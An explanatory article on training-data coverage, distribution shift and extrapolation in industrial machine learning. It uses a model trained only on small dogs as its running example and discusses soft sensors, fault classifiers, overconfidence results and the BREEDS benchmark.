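# Training-data coverage and distribution shift in industrial machine learning, with the example of a model trained only on small dogs

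## The dog example and what it says about industrial models

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Engineers fit those numbers to past examples, called the training data, and then apply the function to new cases. Coverage is the degree to which the training data include the situations in which people will use the model. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model receives in use. Both matter in factories, power stations and chemical plants because plant records come from particular machines, products and periods, while the model has to work under whatever conditions the plant runs in later.

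Suppose someone trains a recogniser to decide whether a picture shows a dog, and every dog in the training pictures belongs to a small breed, such as the Chihuahua, pug or dachshund. The remaining pictures show cats, chairs, horses and other non-dogs. A user then submits a picture of a Great Dane. None of the dogs in training were tall with long legs, and the horses, which were, were labelled "not a dog". The recogniser may still get it right, since a Great Dane has a dog's muzzle and paws, but that depends on which features it learned to use. Image researchers study this question by keeping some subtypes of a class out of training.

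In a numerical version of the example, an estimator predicts a dog's weight from its shoulder height, and its training data contain only dogs between 15 and 35 centimetres tall. Given a height of 80 centimetres, it still returns a weight, and nothing in the output marks that weight as a guess. Many curves fit the small dogs about equally well but give very different weights at 80 centimetres, so the estimate there depends on the method the engineer chose.

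In a plant, operating conditions correspond to breeds. An operating condition is one combination of the factors under which equipment runs, such as load, speed, feed material, product grade and ambient temperature. The operating range is all the conditions under which the model will be used. The small breeds correspond to the conditions in the plant's records, and the Great Dane to a condition missing from them, such as a higher load, a feed from a new supplier, or a fault that has not yet occurred on that equipment.

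If a model only separates healthy machines from faulty ones, a new kind of fault is like a large dog shown to a model trained only on small dogs, because it belongs to a class the model already has. If the model must name the fault, none of its possible outputs is correct for a new kind, which is more like a fox shown to a model that can only answer "dog" or "cat". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses the fox example to illustrate classes that appear only after training.

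Four kinds of industrial model come up often in this subject. A soft sensor estimates a quantity that is hard to measure, such as product purity, from quantities that are easy to measure, such as temperatures and flows. A fault classifier labels signals such as vibration or motor current as healthy or as showing a fault. A visual inspection model judges camera images of parts or products. At the GE Appliances plant in NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026), for example, the system stops part of the line if a camera detects the wrong gasket on an oven. A demand or load forecast predicts how much electricity, heat or product customers will need, usually from the weather, the calendar and past consumption.

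### Training and the same-distribution assumption

Training works by trial and error. The computer runs the model on the examples, measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers, changes the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce that error, and repeats. Scale AI's *Training and Building Machine Learning Models* describes training this way and adds that most models have far too many weights for anyone to set by hand.

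In symbols, let f be the model, x an input, y the correct output and L a function that measures the error on one example. Training looks for the f that makes the average error over the n training examples as small as possible:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This average is the empirical risk. The engineer cares about the true risk, which is the expected error over the cases that will arise in use. As Tamang and colleagues explain, the empirical risk approximates the true risk when the examples are numerous and come independently from the same distribution as the later cases. Most of supervised learning relies on that assumption. It does not guarantee anything about inputs that the training distribution does not produce, because an example that is not in the sum has no influence on which f the training selects.

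Engineers normally check a model by setting aside a random share of the records, perhaps a fifth, and measuring the error on those. This catches a model that has memorised its examples but cannot catch a gap in coverage, because the records set aside have the same gap as the training records. If the collection has no large dogs, a random fifth of it has none either.

Suppose a fault classifier errs on 2% of cases in conditions that the records cover, and the plant will spend 20% of its time in conditions that they omit. If the error rate in the omitted conditions is 5%, the overall rate in use is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.6%. If it is 40%, the overall rate is 9.6%. A test set drawn at random from the records would give an error rate of about 2% in both cases, and a larger one would only make that estimate more precise.

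A condition that is rare in the records causes nearly the same trouble as one that is missing. *Why AI Projects Fail, Part 4* describes an X-ray system trained on 100,000 images, very few of which show a hernia. Such a system can have high accuracy on both the training and the test images and still do badly on hernias. If hernias made up 0.1% of the test images, missing every one would lower its accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

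Measurements on industrial data support this, though not on every task. In *Domain shifts in industrial condition monitoring*, Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider (2025) compared two ways of testing models on seven tasks, most of them about wear or faults in equipment. When they split the records at random, every model was nearly perfect on five of the seven. When they instead held out a whole group of records at a time, such as all those from one motor load or one machine, accuracy generally fell. The worst case was a task that involved classifying the wear of an electromechanical axis into five stages. On a device absent from training, accuracy dropped almost to random guessing, which is about 20% for five equally common stages. On two other tasks, however, a few models stayed nearly perfect. The random-split results did not show which tasks would suffer.

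A model may also score well on an easier task than the one the plant needs it to do. In *Beyond Industrial AI*, a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Sharp describes a neural network that engineers built to reproduce the frequency spectrum of a physical process. Its output identified the operating condition correctly every time, yet the network did not generalise across operating conditions. Sharp concluded that training had included too few conditions, that those few were easy to tell apart, and that the network was producing an average spectrum instead of following the process.

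### Three ways in which the data can change

The joint distribution of inputs X and correct outputs Y equals P(X) × P(Y|X), the distribution of inputs times the distribution of outputs given each input. It also equals P(Y) × P(X|Y), the distribution of outputs times the distribution of inputs given each output. The usual names for types of distribution shift depend on which factor changes.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a soft sensor might estimate the moisture of a powder leaving a dryer from air temperature, air flow and feed rate, with training data that cover feed rates from 50 to 80 tonnes an hour. If the plant then raises production to 95 tonnes an hour, the sensor receives new readings, but the physics of drying has not changed, so any given set of readings would still go with the same moisture. The same kind of shift occurs when the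 dog estimator receives the height of a Great Dane. The recogniser's case is more specifically called subpopulation shift, because the groups within the class "dog" have changed.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, suppose an inspection camera flags 90% of defective castings and 2% of good ones. If 1% of castings are defective, 10,000 castings produce 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones, and the camera misses 10 defects. A poor batch of metal then raises the defect rate to 10%, but the defects look the same as before. The camera's error rates for good and defective castings stay the same, but it now misses 100 defects in every 10,000 castings, and most of its alarms are correct. An alarm threshold or staffing plan based on the old defect rate no longer fits.

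Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). As the catalyst in a reactor ages, the same temperature, pressure and flow give less product. A soft sensor fitted when the catalyst was fresh then reads too high, even on inputs that occur thousands of times in its training data. Tamang and colleagues use "concept shift" more broadly, to include new classes such as the fox.

Real events seldom fit just one of these terms, and the right term can depend on which variables the plant records. If the dryer model did not have feed rate as an input, running at 95 tonnes an hour would be a concept shift instead of a covariate shift, because the same air temperature and air flow would go with wetter powder than before. Goodarzi and colleagues list changes in load, speed, temperature and pressure, and the substitution of another machine, as causes of covariate shift. Covariate shift is a strong assumption for a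 substituted machine, since two machines with the same wear may well produce different signals.

### What counts as a gap

The density of the training inputs is p_train(x), and the density of the inputs in use is p_use(x). A coverage gap is a region of inputs where p_train is zero or nearly zero and p_use is not. An input from such a region is out-of-distribution, and a prediction for it is an extrapolation if the input lies outside the region that the training data occupy. The definition sets no threshold for "nearly zero". Ten records from a new product grade may be enough if the quantity of interest changes slowly and the sensors are accurate, but far too few if the quantity changes quickly.

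A gap in the training data is more serious than a change in proportions. Suppose that high-load records make up 10% of the training data and that high load will make up 90% of use. Statisticians can correct for this by giving each record the weight p_use(x)/p_train(x), so that a high-load record counts 9 times and a low-load record about 0.11 times. The result then depends mostly on the few high-load records, which makes it noisier, but those records still provide information. With no high-load records, the correction divides by zero. Tamang and colleagues note in their survey that domain adaptation methods, which adjust a model to new conditions using unlabelled data from them, also require the new inputs to overlap with the old.

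The point holds for any method. *AI learns to mimic process dynamics*, an article by the automation supplier ABB about building process models from historical data, calls it a fundamental scientific limit that no algorithm can extract information the data do not contain. Its example is an operating condition the process has never visited. In Control's *Unlocking the real value of AI, ML in process automation*, Julie Smith, who leads process control at the chemical company DuPont, applies the same reasoning to faults. To predict equipment failures, a model needs failures in its training data, and these are scarce because nobody wants to cause them. A physical law or a simulation can supply information that the data lack. A model may also happen to be right about conditions its training data don't cover, but the data give no grounds for expecting it to be.

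### Gaps and drift

A gap in the training data exists when the model goes into service, while drift is a later change in the inputs or in their relation to the output. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for smaller manufacturers, illustrates a gap with a factory that runs two shifts but has training data from only one, so the model may perform poorly during the other. NIST's *Back to Basics* illustrates drift with a model that estimates heating and air conditioning use from historical weather data and deteriorates as the weather patterns, the sensors or the use of the building change.

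An engineer can look for a gap before approving the model by comparing the records with the planned operating range. The second shift, for example, is already on the rota. The engineer has to check for drift during operation, because the change has not yet happened when the model is approved. To close a gap, the engineer adds data from the missing condition and keeps the old records, which remain correct. After a concept shift, some old records are wrong for the present plant, and training on them again makes the model worse.

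The date of the first error is a poor guide to whether the cause is a coverage gap or drift. A forecasting model trained on records from April to September may work well until December and then fail. On a chart of its errors this looks like drift, but winter was always part of the operating range and the records never included one. The NIST guide describes an extreme case in which developers trained and evaluated a monitoring system on a single day of production, and it failed when the plant extended its use. Drift can also create new gaps. Smith notes that multi-product plants frequently introduce new formulations, each of which may take the process into conditions it has not run in before.

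### Where the analogy stops

Anyone can see that a Great Dane is large, and would hesitate to trust a model trained on pugs. An operator looking at sensor readings often has no such cue. For example, a cooling system's records might include loads from 40% to 100% and water temperatures from 8 to 28 °C, but loads above 80% only in winter, when the water was cold. If the plant runs at 95% load with 26 °C water one summer, neither reading sets off an alarm, because both are within their historical limits. But the combination is new, so a model that takes both as inputs is extrapolating.

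The number of such combinations grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables, each sorted into low, medium and high, give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. A year of hourly records has 8,760 entries, which can cover at most 15% of them. Many combinations are physically impossible, so the data doesn't need to include them, but nobody has a list of the ones the plant will reach next year.

Errors are also easier to notice in the dog example than in a plant. Whoever submits the picture of the Great Dane already knows the answer and sees the mistake immediately. A plant installs a soft sensor because the true value is slow or expensive to obtain, so the controller may already have acted on a wrong estimate by the time the laboratory result arrives hours later.

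## What models do with inputs beyond their training data

A dog's resting energy need is the energy it uses in a day for breathing, circulation, digestion and other basic functions. Veterinarians estimate it as 70 × (weight in kg)^0.75 kilocalories. For a 4.5 kg dog, the American Animal Hospital Association's guidance *weight reduction in the obese pet* gives 70 × 4.5^0.75 = 216 kcal a day. Pet Nutrition Alliance's *Calculating Calories Based on Pet Needs* (2023) explains that energy use follows body surface area. The exponent is below 1 because a heavy animal has less surface per kilogram than a light one.

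Because the formula gives an answer at every weight, extrapolation errors are easy to calculate. Suppose an engineer does not know the formula and has data on nine small dogs, one at each whole-number weight from 2 to 10 kg. Their energy needs follow the formula exactly and range from 118 to 394 kcal. The engineer fits five kinds of model to these data and applies each to a 70 kg Great Dane, for which the formula gives 1,694 kcal.

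| Model | Largest error from 2 to 10 kg (kcal) | Estimate at 70 kg (kcal) | Error at 70 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 8.6 | 2,453 | 45% too high |
| Quadratic curve | 1.2 | −794 | Impossible value |
| Decision tree, one dog per group | 0 | 394 | 77% too low |
| Gaussian process | About 0 | 263 | 84% too low |
| Power law | 0 | 1,694 | None |

### How each model arrives at its estimate

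The best-fitting straight line for the nine dogs is 57.9 + 34.22 × weight. Because the true curve flattens as weight rises, the line overestimates by 12% at 20 kg, 28% at 40 kg and 45% at 70 kg. Standard statistical software would also give a 95% prediction interval for the Great Dane, here about 2,350 to 2,560 kcal, but the true figure is far below it. The interval accounts for scatter around the line and uncertainty about its slope, but its calculation assumes that the relation is a straight line, which is false here.

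Adding a squared term reduces the largest error on the small dogs from 8.6 to 1.2 kcal, but the curve then peaks at about 28 kg and drops below zero at about 56 kg. An engineer who compared the two models by testing them on more small dogs would pick the quadratic. At 70 kg, the quadratic's error is easier to notice because it predicts a negative energy need, whereas the linear model's 2,453 kcal looks reasonable.

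A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of thresholds, such as whether the dog weighs more than 9.5 kg, and returns the average of the training examples in the same group. All dogs above the last threshold get the same estimate. If each group contains one training dog, that estimate is 394 kcal, which is what the 10 kg dog needs. If the last group contains the dogs of 8, 9 and 10 kg, the estimate is 363 kcal, the same as from a nearest-neighbour model that averages the three closest dogs. A random forest averages many trees, so its estimate cannot exceed the largest training value either. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees and can slightly overshoot that value, but its estimate also stays constant beyond the outermost thresholds.

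A Gaussian process bases its estimate on how similar the new input is to each training input. With the usual smooth kernel, the similarity of two weights x and x′ is exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), where the length scale ℓ determines how fast similarity decreases with distance. If ℓ is 5 kg, the similarity between the Great Dane and the 10 kg dog is exp(−72), which is effectively zero. The estimate then reverts to the model's constant mean, here the average of the nine training values.

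The Gaussian process also gives an interval, which widens with distance from the data up to a maximum that depends on the model's settings. If the engineer sets the model's standard deviation to 90 kcal, roughly the spread of the training values, the 95% interval for the Great Dane runs from about 87 to 439 kcal. This is far wider than the interval for a 6 kg dog, which signals that the input is unfamiliar, but its upper end is still more than 1,200 kcal below the true value. Software usually chooses these settings from the data. For a curve this smooth, it may well choose a long length scale, and the estimate at 70 kg may then be some way from the mean.

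Taking logarithms of both sides turns the power law, energy = a × weight^b, into a straight line, log(energy) = log(a) + b × log(weight). Fitting that line to the nine dogs gives a = 70 and b = 0.75, so the estimate for the Great Dane is exact. By choosing the power law, the engineer supplied the information that the same form holds up to 70 kg, which data from the nine dogs cannot show.

### Choosing the right form

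The exponent is uncertain even for real dogs. *Energy Requirements of Adult Dogs* (Bermingham, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) combined data on 70 groups of dogs from 29 publications to study the maintenance energy need, which is what a dog must eat to keep its weight steady and is higher than the resting need. The best-fitting power law had an exponent of 0.93 instead of 0.75, and it explained only about 64% of the variation between groups. The energy need also varied with how the dogs were housed, what they were used for and whether they were neutered.

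Bermingham and colleagues' table includes average values for kennel dogs of three breeds: 206 kcal a day for Papillons weighing 3.0 kg, 1,386 for Labradors weighing 29.8 kg and 3,020 for Great Danes weighing 62.8 kg. Scaling up from the Papillons by body weight with an exponent of 0.75 gives 2,016 kcal for the Great Danes, which is 33% too low. An exponent of 0.93 gives about 3,485, which is 15% too high, even though the researchers fitted that exponent to data that included the Great Danes. A straight line through the Papillons and the Labradors gives 2,838, only 6% too low. Three averages prove little about dogs in general, and the breeds may differ in more than size. The researchers asked for more data on toy and giant breeds.

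Engineers often know the form of a relationship from physics. For instance, the power a fan draws rises roughly with the cube of its speed. If the records cover only speeds from 40% to 60% of the maximum, a straight line fitted to them predicts about half the true power at full speed. A decision tree predicts at most 22% of it, because it cannot exceed the highest power in the records (0.6³ = 0.216). A cubic law with one unknown constant, fitted to the same records, gives about the right answer. Hybrid models build such knowledge into a learned model. But physical laws have a limited range too, and the cube law no longer fits if someone closes a damper in the duct.

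With two or more inputs, models also differ in how they treat a new combination of familiar values. In the cooling system that had run at loads above 80% only in winter, a tree that splits on load first groups every high-load case with winter records. Its estimate for 95% load in summer is therefore based on winter records, and water temperature has almost no effect on it. A tree that splits on temperature first groups the same summer case with warm-water records at lower loads. A linear model adds the usual effect of high load to the usual effect of warm water, which is correct only if the two effects are independent. It is impossible to tell from the records whether warm water makes high load more demanding than usual.

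Walters ran a similar comparison on molecules in *Why Don't Machine Learning Models Extrapolate?* He trained three models to estimate molecular weight from chemical structure, using 750 molecules lighter than 400 units. The models were LightGBM, which uses gradient-boosted trees; ChemProp, a neural network that works on the graph of atoms and bonds; and linear regression. All three did reasonably well on other molecules below 400, with correlations above 0.70 between estimated and true weights. On 250 molecules weighing 500 to 800, linear regression extrapolated well, but LightGBM and ChemProp estimated almost all the weights to be below 400, and their estimates had no correlation with the true weights.

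Molecular weight suits linear regression unusually well, because it is a sum over atoms and the regression's inputs were counts of molecular fragments. Walters warns that a linear model cannot represent the non-linear relations that the other methods can. He also gives a general rule that a model can only predict values within the range of its training set, but his own linear regression predicted values outside that range. The rule holds for tree-based models, and whether it holds for neural networks depends on the design and the input.

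### Neural networks along a straight path

A feedforward neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple function called the activation. The most common activation is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The graph of a ReLU network's output is therefore made of finitely many flat pieces, which meet where some unit switches between zero and positive. As an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, the switching eventually stops, and the output then changes at a constant rate.

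That argument does not show where the straight part begins. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that it begins almost at the edge of the training data. They trained networks on several non-linear functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs beyond the training range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation for every function and at every depth, width and learning rate they tested.

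They also proved a version of the result. Let v be a direction, t the distance from the origin in that direction and h a further step. For a two-layer ReLU network f trained with squared error,

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v × h as t → ∞

where the slope β_v depends on the training data and the direction. The difference between the actual slope and β_v shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps, a setting that theorists call the neural tangent kernel regime. The experiments used ordinary networks, and they are the better reason to expect this behaviour in practice.

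For the dog estimator, a ReLU network can therefore follow the curve closely from 2 to 10 kg and then continue in a straight line. The formula's slope at 10 kg is 29.5 kcal per kilogram. A network that kept that slope would predict 394 + 60 × 29.5 = 2,164 kcal for the Great Dane, about 28% too high. The network's actual slope would vary somewhat with the training run.

Xu and colleagues confirmed that such networks fail to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The networks extrapolated linear functions well, but only with suitable training data. The theorem for the linear case requires training inputs in every direction from the origin. When the researchers held one input constant in training, or restricted some inputs to one sign, errors outside the training data grew much larger, even though the true function was linear.

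Plant data often break this condition because controllers hold variables constant. If a reactor has always run at 180 °C, the records don't show the effect of temperature, and the network's response to a set point of 190 °C is arbitrary. The restriction to one sign is less of a problem. Loads and flows are never negative, but engineers normally subtract the average from each input before training, which moves the origin to the middle of the data. Missing combinations remain a problem, as in the researchers' example of a collection of pictures in which camels appear only in deserts.

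The activation also affects extrapolation, and the networks generally did well when it resembled the function they had to learn. Networks with a tanh activation, which levels off at both ends, extrapolated a tanh function well if the training range was wide enough, but did poorly on other functions. A two-layer network with a squared activation extrapolated a quadratic, but a four-layer one did not, because stacking the layers produces higher powers.

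An engineer can also help a ReLU network extrapolate by transforming its inputs and outputs. If weight and energy are both expressed as logarithms, the relation between them is linear, and the network has a fair chance of continuing it correctly. Xu and colleagues argue that graph neural networks, which process networks of connected items, sometimes work on graphs much larger than those in training because their design already contains the non-linear steps of the task, leaving only linear ones to learn. They tested this explanation on finding the best-connected node in a graph, finding shortest paths and predicting how several bodies move under their mutual attraction. The approach still requires someone to know, or to find by searching through designs, which non-linear steps the task needs.

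### Confidence far from the data

A classifier has an extra problem because it turns its internal scores into probabilities. For two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the two scores, and the confidence in the favoured class is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

For example, a linear fault classifier might use a single vibration reading, with the boundary between healthy and faulty at 4 mm/s and the log-odds of a fault rising by 2 for each additional 1 mm/s.

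| Vibration (mm/s) | Distance from the boundary (mm/s) | Log-odds of a fault | Confidence in a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 5 | 10 | 0.99995 |

If the training records stop at 6 mm/s, the classifier is most confident above that value, where it has no data. A reading of 9 mm/s might come from a larger motor that normally vibrates that much, but the classifier would still put the chance that the motor is healthy at about 1 in 22,000.

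Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. When almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, each class score eventually becomes a linear function of α. The gap between the highest score and the others then grows without limit, and the confidence tends to 1. The theorem requires a condition on the network's weights that an ordinary trained network is very unlikely to violate. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfident classifiers, does not help because the gap still grows.

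The researchers gave image classifiers random noise and multiplied its pixel values until the classifiers' confidence reached 99.9%. The median multiplier was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8.1 and 28.1 for networks trained on three collections of colour photographs. Pixel values have a fixed maximum, so most of these scaled inputs were not valid images. When the researchers brought the scaled noise back within the valid range, at least 98.7% of it still got a confidence above 95%.

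Unscaled images gave a milder result. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, had an average confidence of 0.95 on new photographs of the same kinds. Its average confidence was lower on house numbers (0.80), classrooms (0.74) and noise (0.83), but still far above the 0.10 that a classifier should have when it has no basis for choosing among ten classes.

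Hein and colleagues then trained the networks to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise images, including noise optimised to raise their confidence. The error rate on ordinary photographs hardly changed. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.26 on house numbers but stayed at about 0.74 on classrooms. Even after this training, the researchers could still reach 99.9% confidence with a large enough multiplier.

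Some models become less confident as inputs get farther from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues also proved this and calculated how far away an input has to be for it to happen. The Gaussian process returns to its mean for the same reason.

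### Outputs that return to a constant

Work on images and text seems at first to contradict these results. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the outputs of deep networks tended to move towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best single answer a model could give without using the input. For squared error, that answer is the average of the training outputs. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the share of each class in the training data.

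The researchers tested this on eight image and text datasets, using three loss functions and several network designs. For each set of unfamiliar inputs, they trained a small separate model to tell it apart from the training data, and used that model's success as a measure of how unfamiliar the set was. The more unfamiliar the set, the closer the outputs were on average to the constant. The pattern did not hold for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. The researchers say they cannot yet predict when, or how strongly, it will hold for a given kind of input.

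In Kang and colleagues' explanation, training adjusts the weights to respond strongly to the limited set of patterns that the training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input produces patterns that match the weights less well, so the signal weakens as it goes through the layers. By the last layers, the biases, which are the same for every input, determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues measured this weakening in networks trained on digits and on small photographs, and found that the biases alone gave almost exactly the best constant answer.

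Moving towards a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs may not be cautious in a plant, although it has been described that way. If 99% of the training records come from healthy machines, the best constant answer for a fault classifier is "healthy" with 99% confidence. A strange signal from a machine with an unfamiliar fault may push the output towards that answer and hide the fault. A soft sensor trained with squared error would move towards the average purity in its records, which an operator would read as normal running.

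An engineer can change a model's best constant answer by changing what the model learns to predict. Kang and colleagues set up a task with ten classes in which a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4, and declining to answer scored 0. For a network trained to predict these rewards, the best constant answer is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points for each label and 0 for declining. As the researchers added noise to the images, this network declined more often. An ordinary classifier, whose training included no reward for declining, almost never declined. It scored about as well as the reward-predicting network on familiar images but much worse on unfamiliar ones.

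### Which result applies

The results cover different kinds of inputs outside the training data. Xu's and Hein's theorems cover inputs that grow without limit in a fixed direction. Kang's experiments change the pattern of an image or a text but keep its overall size within the usual bounds, and the theoretical part of that work covers only inputs of length at most 1.

One network can produce both Kang's result and Hein's. Suppose the log-odds between two classes are 0.5 + 0.1α for some unfamiliar pattern, where α is the size of the input. The 0.5 comes from the biases, and the coefficient 0.1 is small because the pattern matches the weights poorly. At normal size, α = 1, the log-odds are 0.6 and the confidence is 0.65, close to the 0.62 that the biases alone would give, which is Kang's result. At α = 100, the log-odds are 10.5 and the confidence is 0.99997, which is Hein's.

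A soft sensor with a handful of inputs is closer to the first situation when one of them rises well above its historical maximum. After the usual rescaling, a 70 kg dog is about 25 standard deviations above the average of the nine small ones, so straight-line behaviour is likely. An inspection camera photographing a new product is closer to the second, since its pixel values cannot leave their fixed range. A model that takes several hundred sensor readings could be in either situation, depending on whether a few readings become extreme or all of them stay within limits and form a new pattern.

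The network's design also matters. Layer normalisation, a common component, rescales the numbers within a layer so that their average and spread are the same for every input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves, again for infinitely wide networks, that one such layer keeps the output within bounds however far the input goes. It confirms this on small test problems where the outputs of standard networks grew out of control. Bounded outputs can still be wrong, so a bound would prevent the dog estimator from giving an estimate of a million kilocalories but would not make 1,694 any more likely.

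### The BREEDS experiment

These theorems don't determine what an image recogniser trained on small breeds does with a Great Dane. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) measured performance in this kind of case. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with a thousand narrow classes, many of them dog breeds. They grouped these into broader classes such as "dog", "bear" or "boat", and randomly split the narrow classes within each group into two halves. The networks trained on photographs from one half, the source, and were tested on photographs from the other, the target. The correct answer was the broad class in both training and testing.

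The researchers formed the groups by starting with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They had to rearrange it because things with related meanings can look very different. Umbrellas and roofs, for instance, are both "coverings" in WordNet. They then created four tasks. The accuracies below are for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

| Task | Broad classes | Narrow classes in each | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy after retraining the last layer |
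|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

Santurkar and colleagues tested six network designs and reported that accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. For ResNet-50, the falls ranged from 29 percentage points on Entity-13 to 46 on Non-living-26. The networks still did far better than chance, which would give about 6% on Living-17, so much of what they had learned carried over to the new subtypes. Designs that were more accurate on the source also tended to keep a larger share of that accuracy on the target. The falls varied widely between broad classes, so the average over all classes is a poor estimate for any one of them.

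The researchers also checked whether the task was too hard. They showed people photographs from two unnamed groups, all from the source half, and asked them to sort new photographs into those groups. People were only slightly less accurate when the new photographs came from the target half, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. In the same two-group test, the best network did better than people on source photographs and worse on target ones. The comparison somewhat favours people because they already knew what dogs, boats and bears look like, although hiding the group names made that knowledge harder to use.

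Retraining only the last layer on photographs from the target half recovered between 58% and 81% of the lost accuracy for ResNet-50. The earlier layers had therefore learned features useful for the new subtypes, and much of the error came from how the last layer combined them. This retraining needs labelled examples of the missing subtypes, which a plant may not have. The recovery percentages are slightly optimistic because the researchers used test accuracy to choose the learning rate.

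Several training methods intended to make networks more robust helped very little or lowered accuracy. Blanking out random patches of the training images raised the target accuracy of a smaller network, ResNet-18, on Living-17 from 58.2% to 59.6%, a change within the margin of error. Adding random noise to the images lowered it to 46.2%, and training on images redrawn in the style of paintings, to discourage reliance on texture, lowered it to 44.0%.

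The main BREEDS tests are probably easier than the case of a recogniser trained only on small dogs. In Living-17, the source breeds for "dog" are the bloodhound and the Pekinese, and the target breeds are the Great Pyrenees and the papillon. Each pair happens to contain one large breed and one small one, so the network has to recognise new breeds but does not have to go beyond the range of sizes in its training data. Training only on small dogs would remove the large end of that range.

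Santurkar and colleagues also tested harder divisions, with source and target subtypes from more distant branches of the hierarchy. Source accuracy was about the same as with random divisions, but target accuracy was considerably lower. Retraining the last layer brought target accuracy to a similar level for both kinds of division. Distance in the hierarchy is not the same as difference in size, but the result supports the general point that leaving out a random selection gives a milder test than leaving out a whole region.

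### Newer models on the same tests

The BREEDS accuracies are from 2020, for networks trained only on the source photographs. Newer methods can do better under the same restriction. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tests generative classifiers, which learn what pictures of each class look like and choose the class that best accounts for a new picture. Ordinary classifiers learn only to tell the classes apart. On Living-17 and Entity-30, the generative classifiers had higher target accuracy than the original BREEDS networks with the same source accuracy, and the advantage was much larger on Entity-30.

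Researchers also use these tasks to study learning from very few examples. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) draws samples of 4, 8 or 16 images from the source half and tests on both halves. Scores from such work are comparable with those of 2020 only if the model was trained from scratch. Many current systems start from a network already trained on a huge general image collection, which almost certainly includes Great Danes. Large breeds are then not new to the model, even if the later, smaller training set omits them. A high score on the target half may mean that the earlier training covered large breeds, which is useful to the user but is not evidence that the model can extrapolate.

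How much pretraining helps a plant depends on what the general collection contains. It will include many photographs of dogs and common objects such as bottles or screws, but few of a particular foundry's casting defects under its own lighting, and no vibration records from its gearboxes. An engineer who adopts a pretrained model therefore has to consider both the general collection and the plant's own training data, but usually has access only to the plant's data.

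## Finding which operating conditions the data leave out

A plant can store every sensor reading for ten years and still have data on only a small part of its operating range. The readings cover only the conditions in which the plant ran, and operators have good reasons to avoid running it in many different conditions.

### Why years of records can be narrow

Automatic control is one reason the data leave out some operating conditions. A controller measures a variable, compares it with a target called the set point, and adjusts something else, such as a valve, to bring the variable back to the target. If the controller works well, the variable hardly moves. In *Control* magazine's interview with Julie Smith of DuPont, the columnist Greg McMillan points out that control transfers variability from the controlled variable to the one the controller adjusts. The records still contain plenty of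 variation, but in a form that can mislead a model.

Suppose steam heats an oil, and the outlet temperature is the inlet temperature plus 10 °C for each tonne of steam an hour. The set point is 80 °C. When the oil arrives at 30 °C, the controller supplies 5 tonnes of steam an hour, and when it arrives at 50 °C, 3 tonnes. The outlet is at 80 °C in every record, so a model trained on these records learns to predict 80 °C whatever the steam flow. If the valve then sticks at 5 tonnes an hour while the oil arrives at 50 °C, the outlet reaches 100 °C and the model still predicts 80 °C. The steam flow and the inlet temperature are each within their historical limits, but the records never show high steam flow together with warm oil, because the controller always reduced the steam when the oil was warm.

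An engineer could break this pattern by changing set points and flows according to a plan and recording the results, a method called design of experiments. McMillan says plants are increasingly unwilling to allow it.

Off-specification material, which fails the plant's quality limits, is scarce for the same reason equipment failures are. Smith's example is a polymer that occasionally has light or dark spots. A physical model can predict the polymer's viscosity but doesn't cover spots. A learned model can learn what is associated with the spots from years of data, provided those data include spotted batches. If 6 out of 2,000 batches had spots, the model has only six examples of them, however many sensors recorded each batch.

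Some products are also rare. A grade that the plant makes for two days a year accounts for 48 of 8,760 hourly records, or about 0.5%. Those records probably come from one or two runs, with one delivery of feed and one kind of weather. Smith's team uses simulated batches to fill such gaps.

Engineers can also create gaps when they clean the data. They often delete readings from start-ups, shutdowns and changes between products, because these readings are erratic and do not represent steady running. That is reasonable if the model is off during those periods, but if it stays on, the training data now omit some of the conditions in which it operates.

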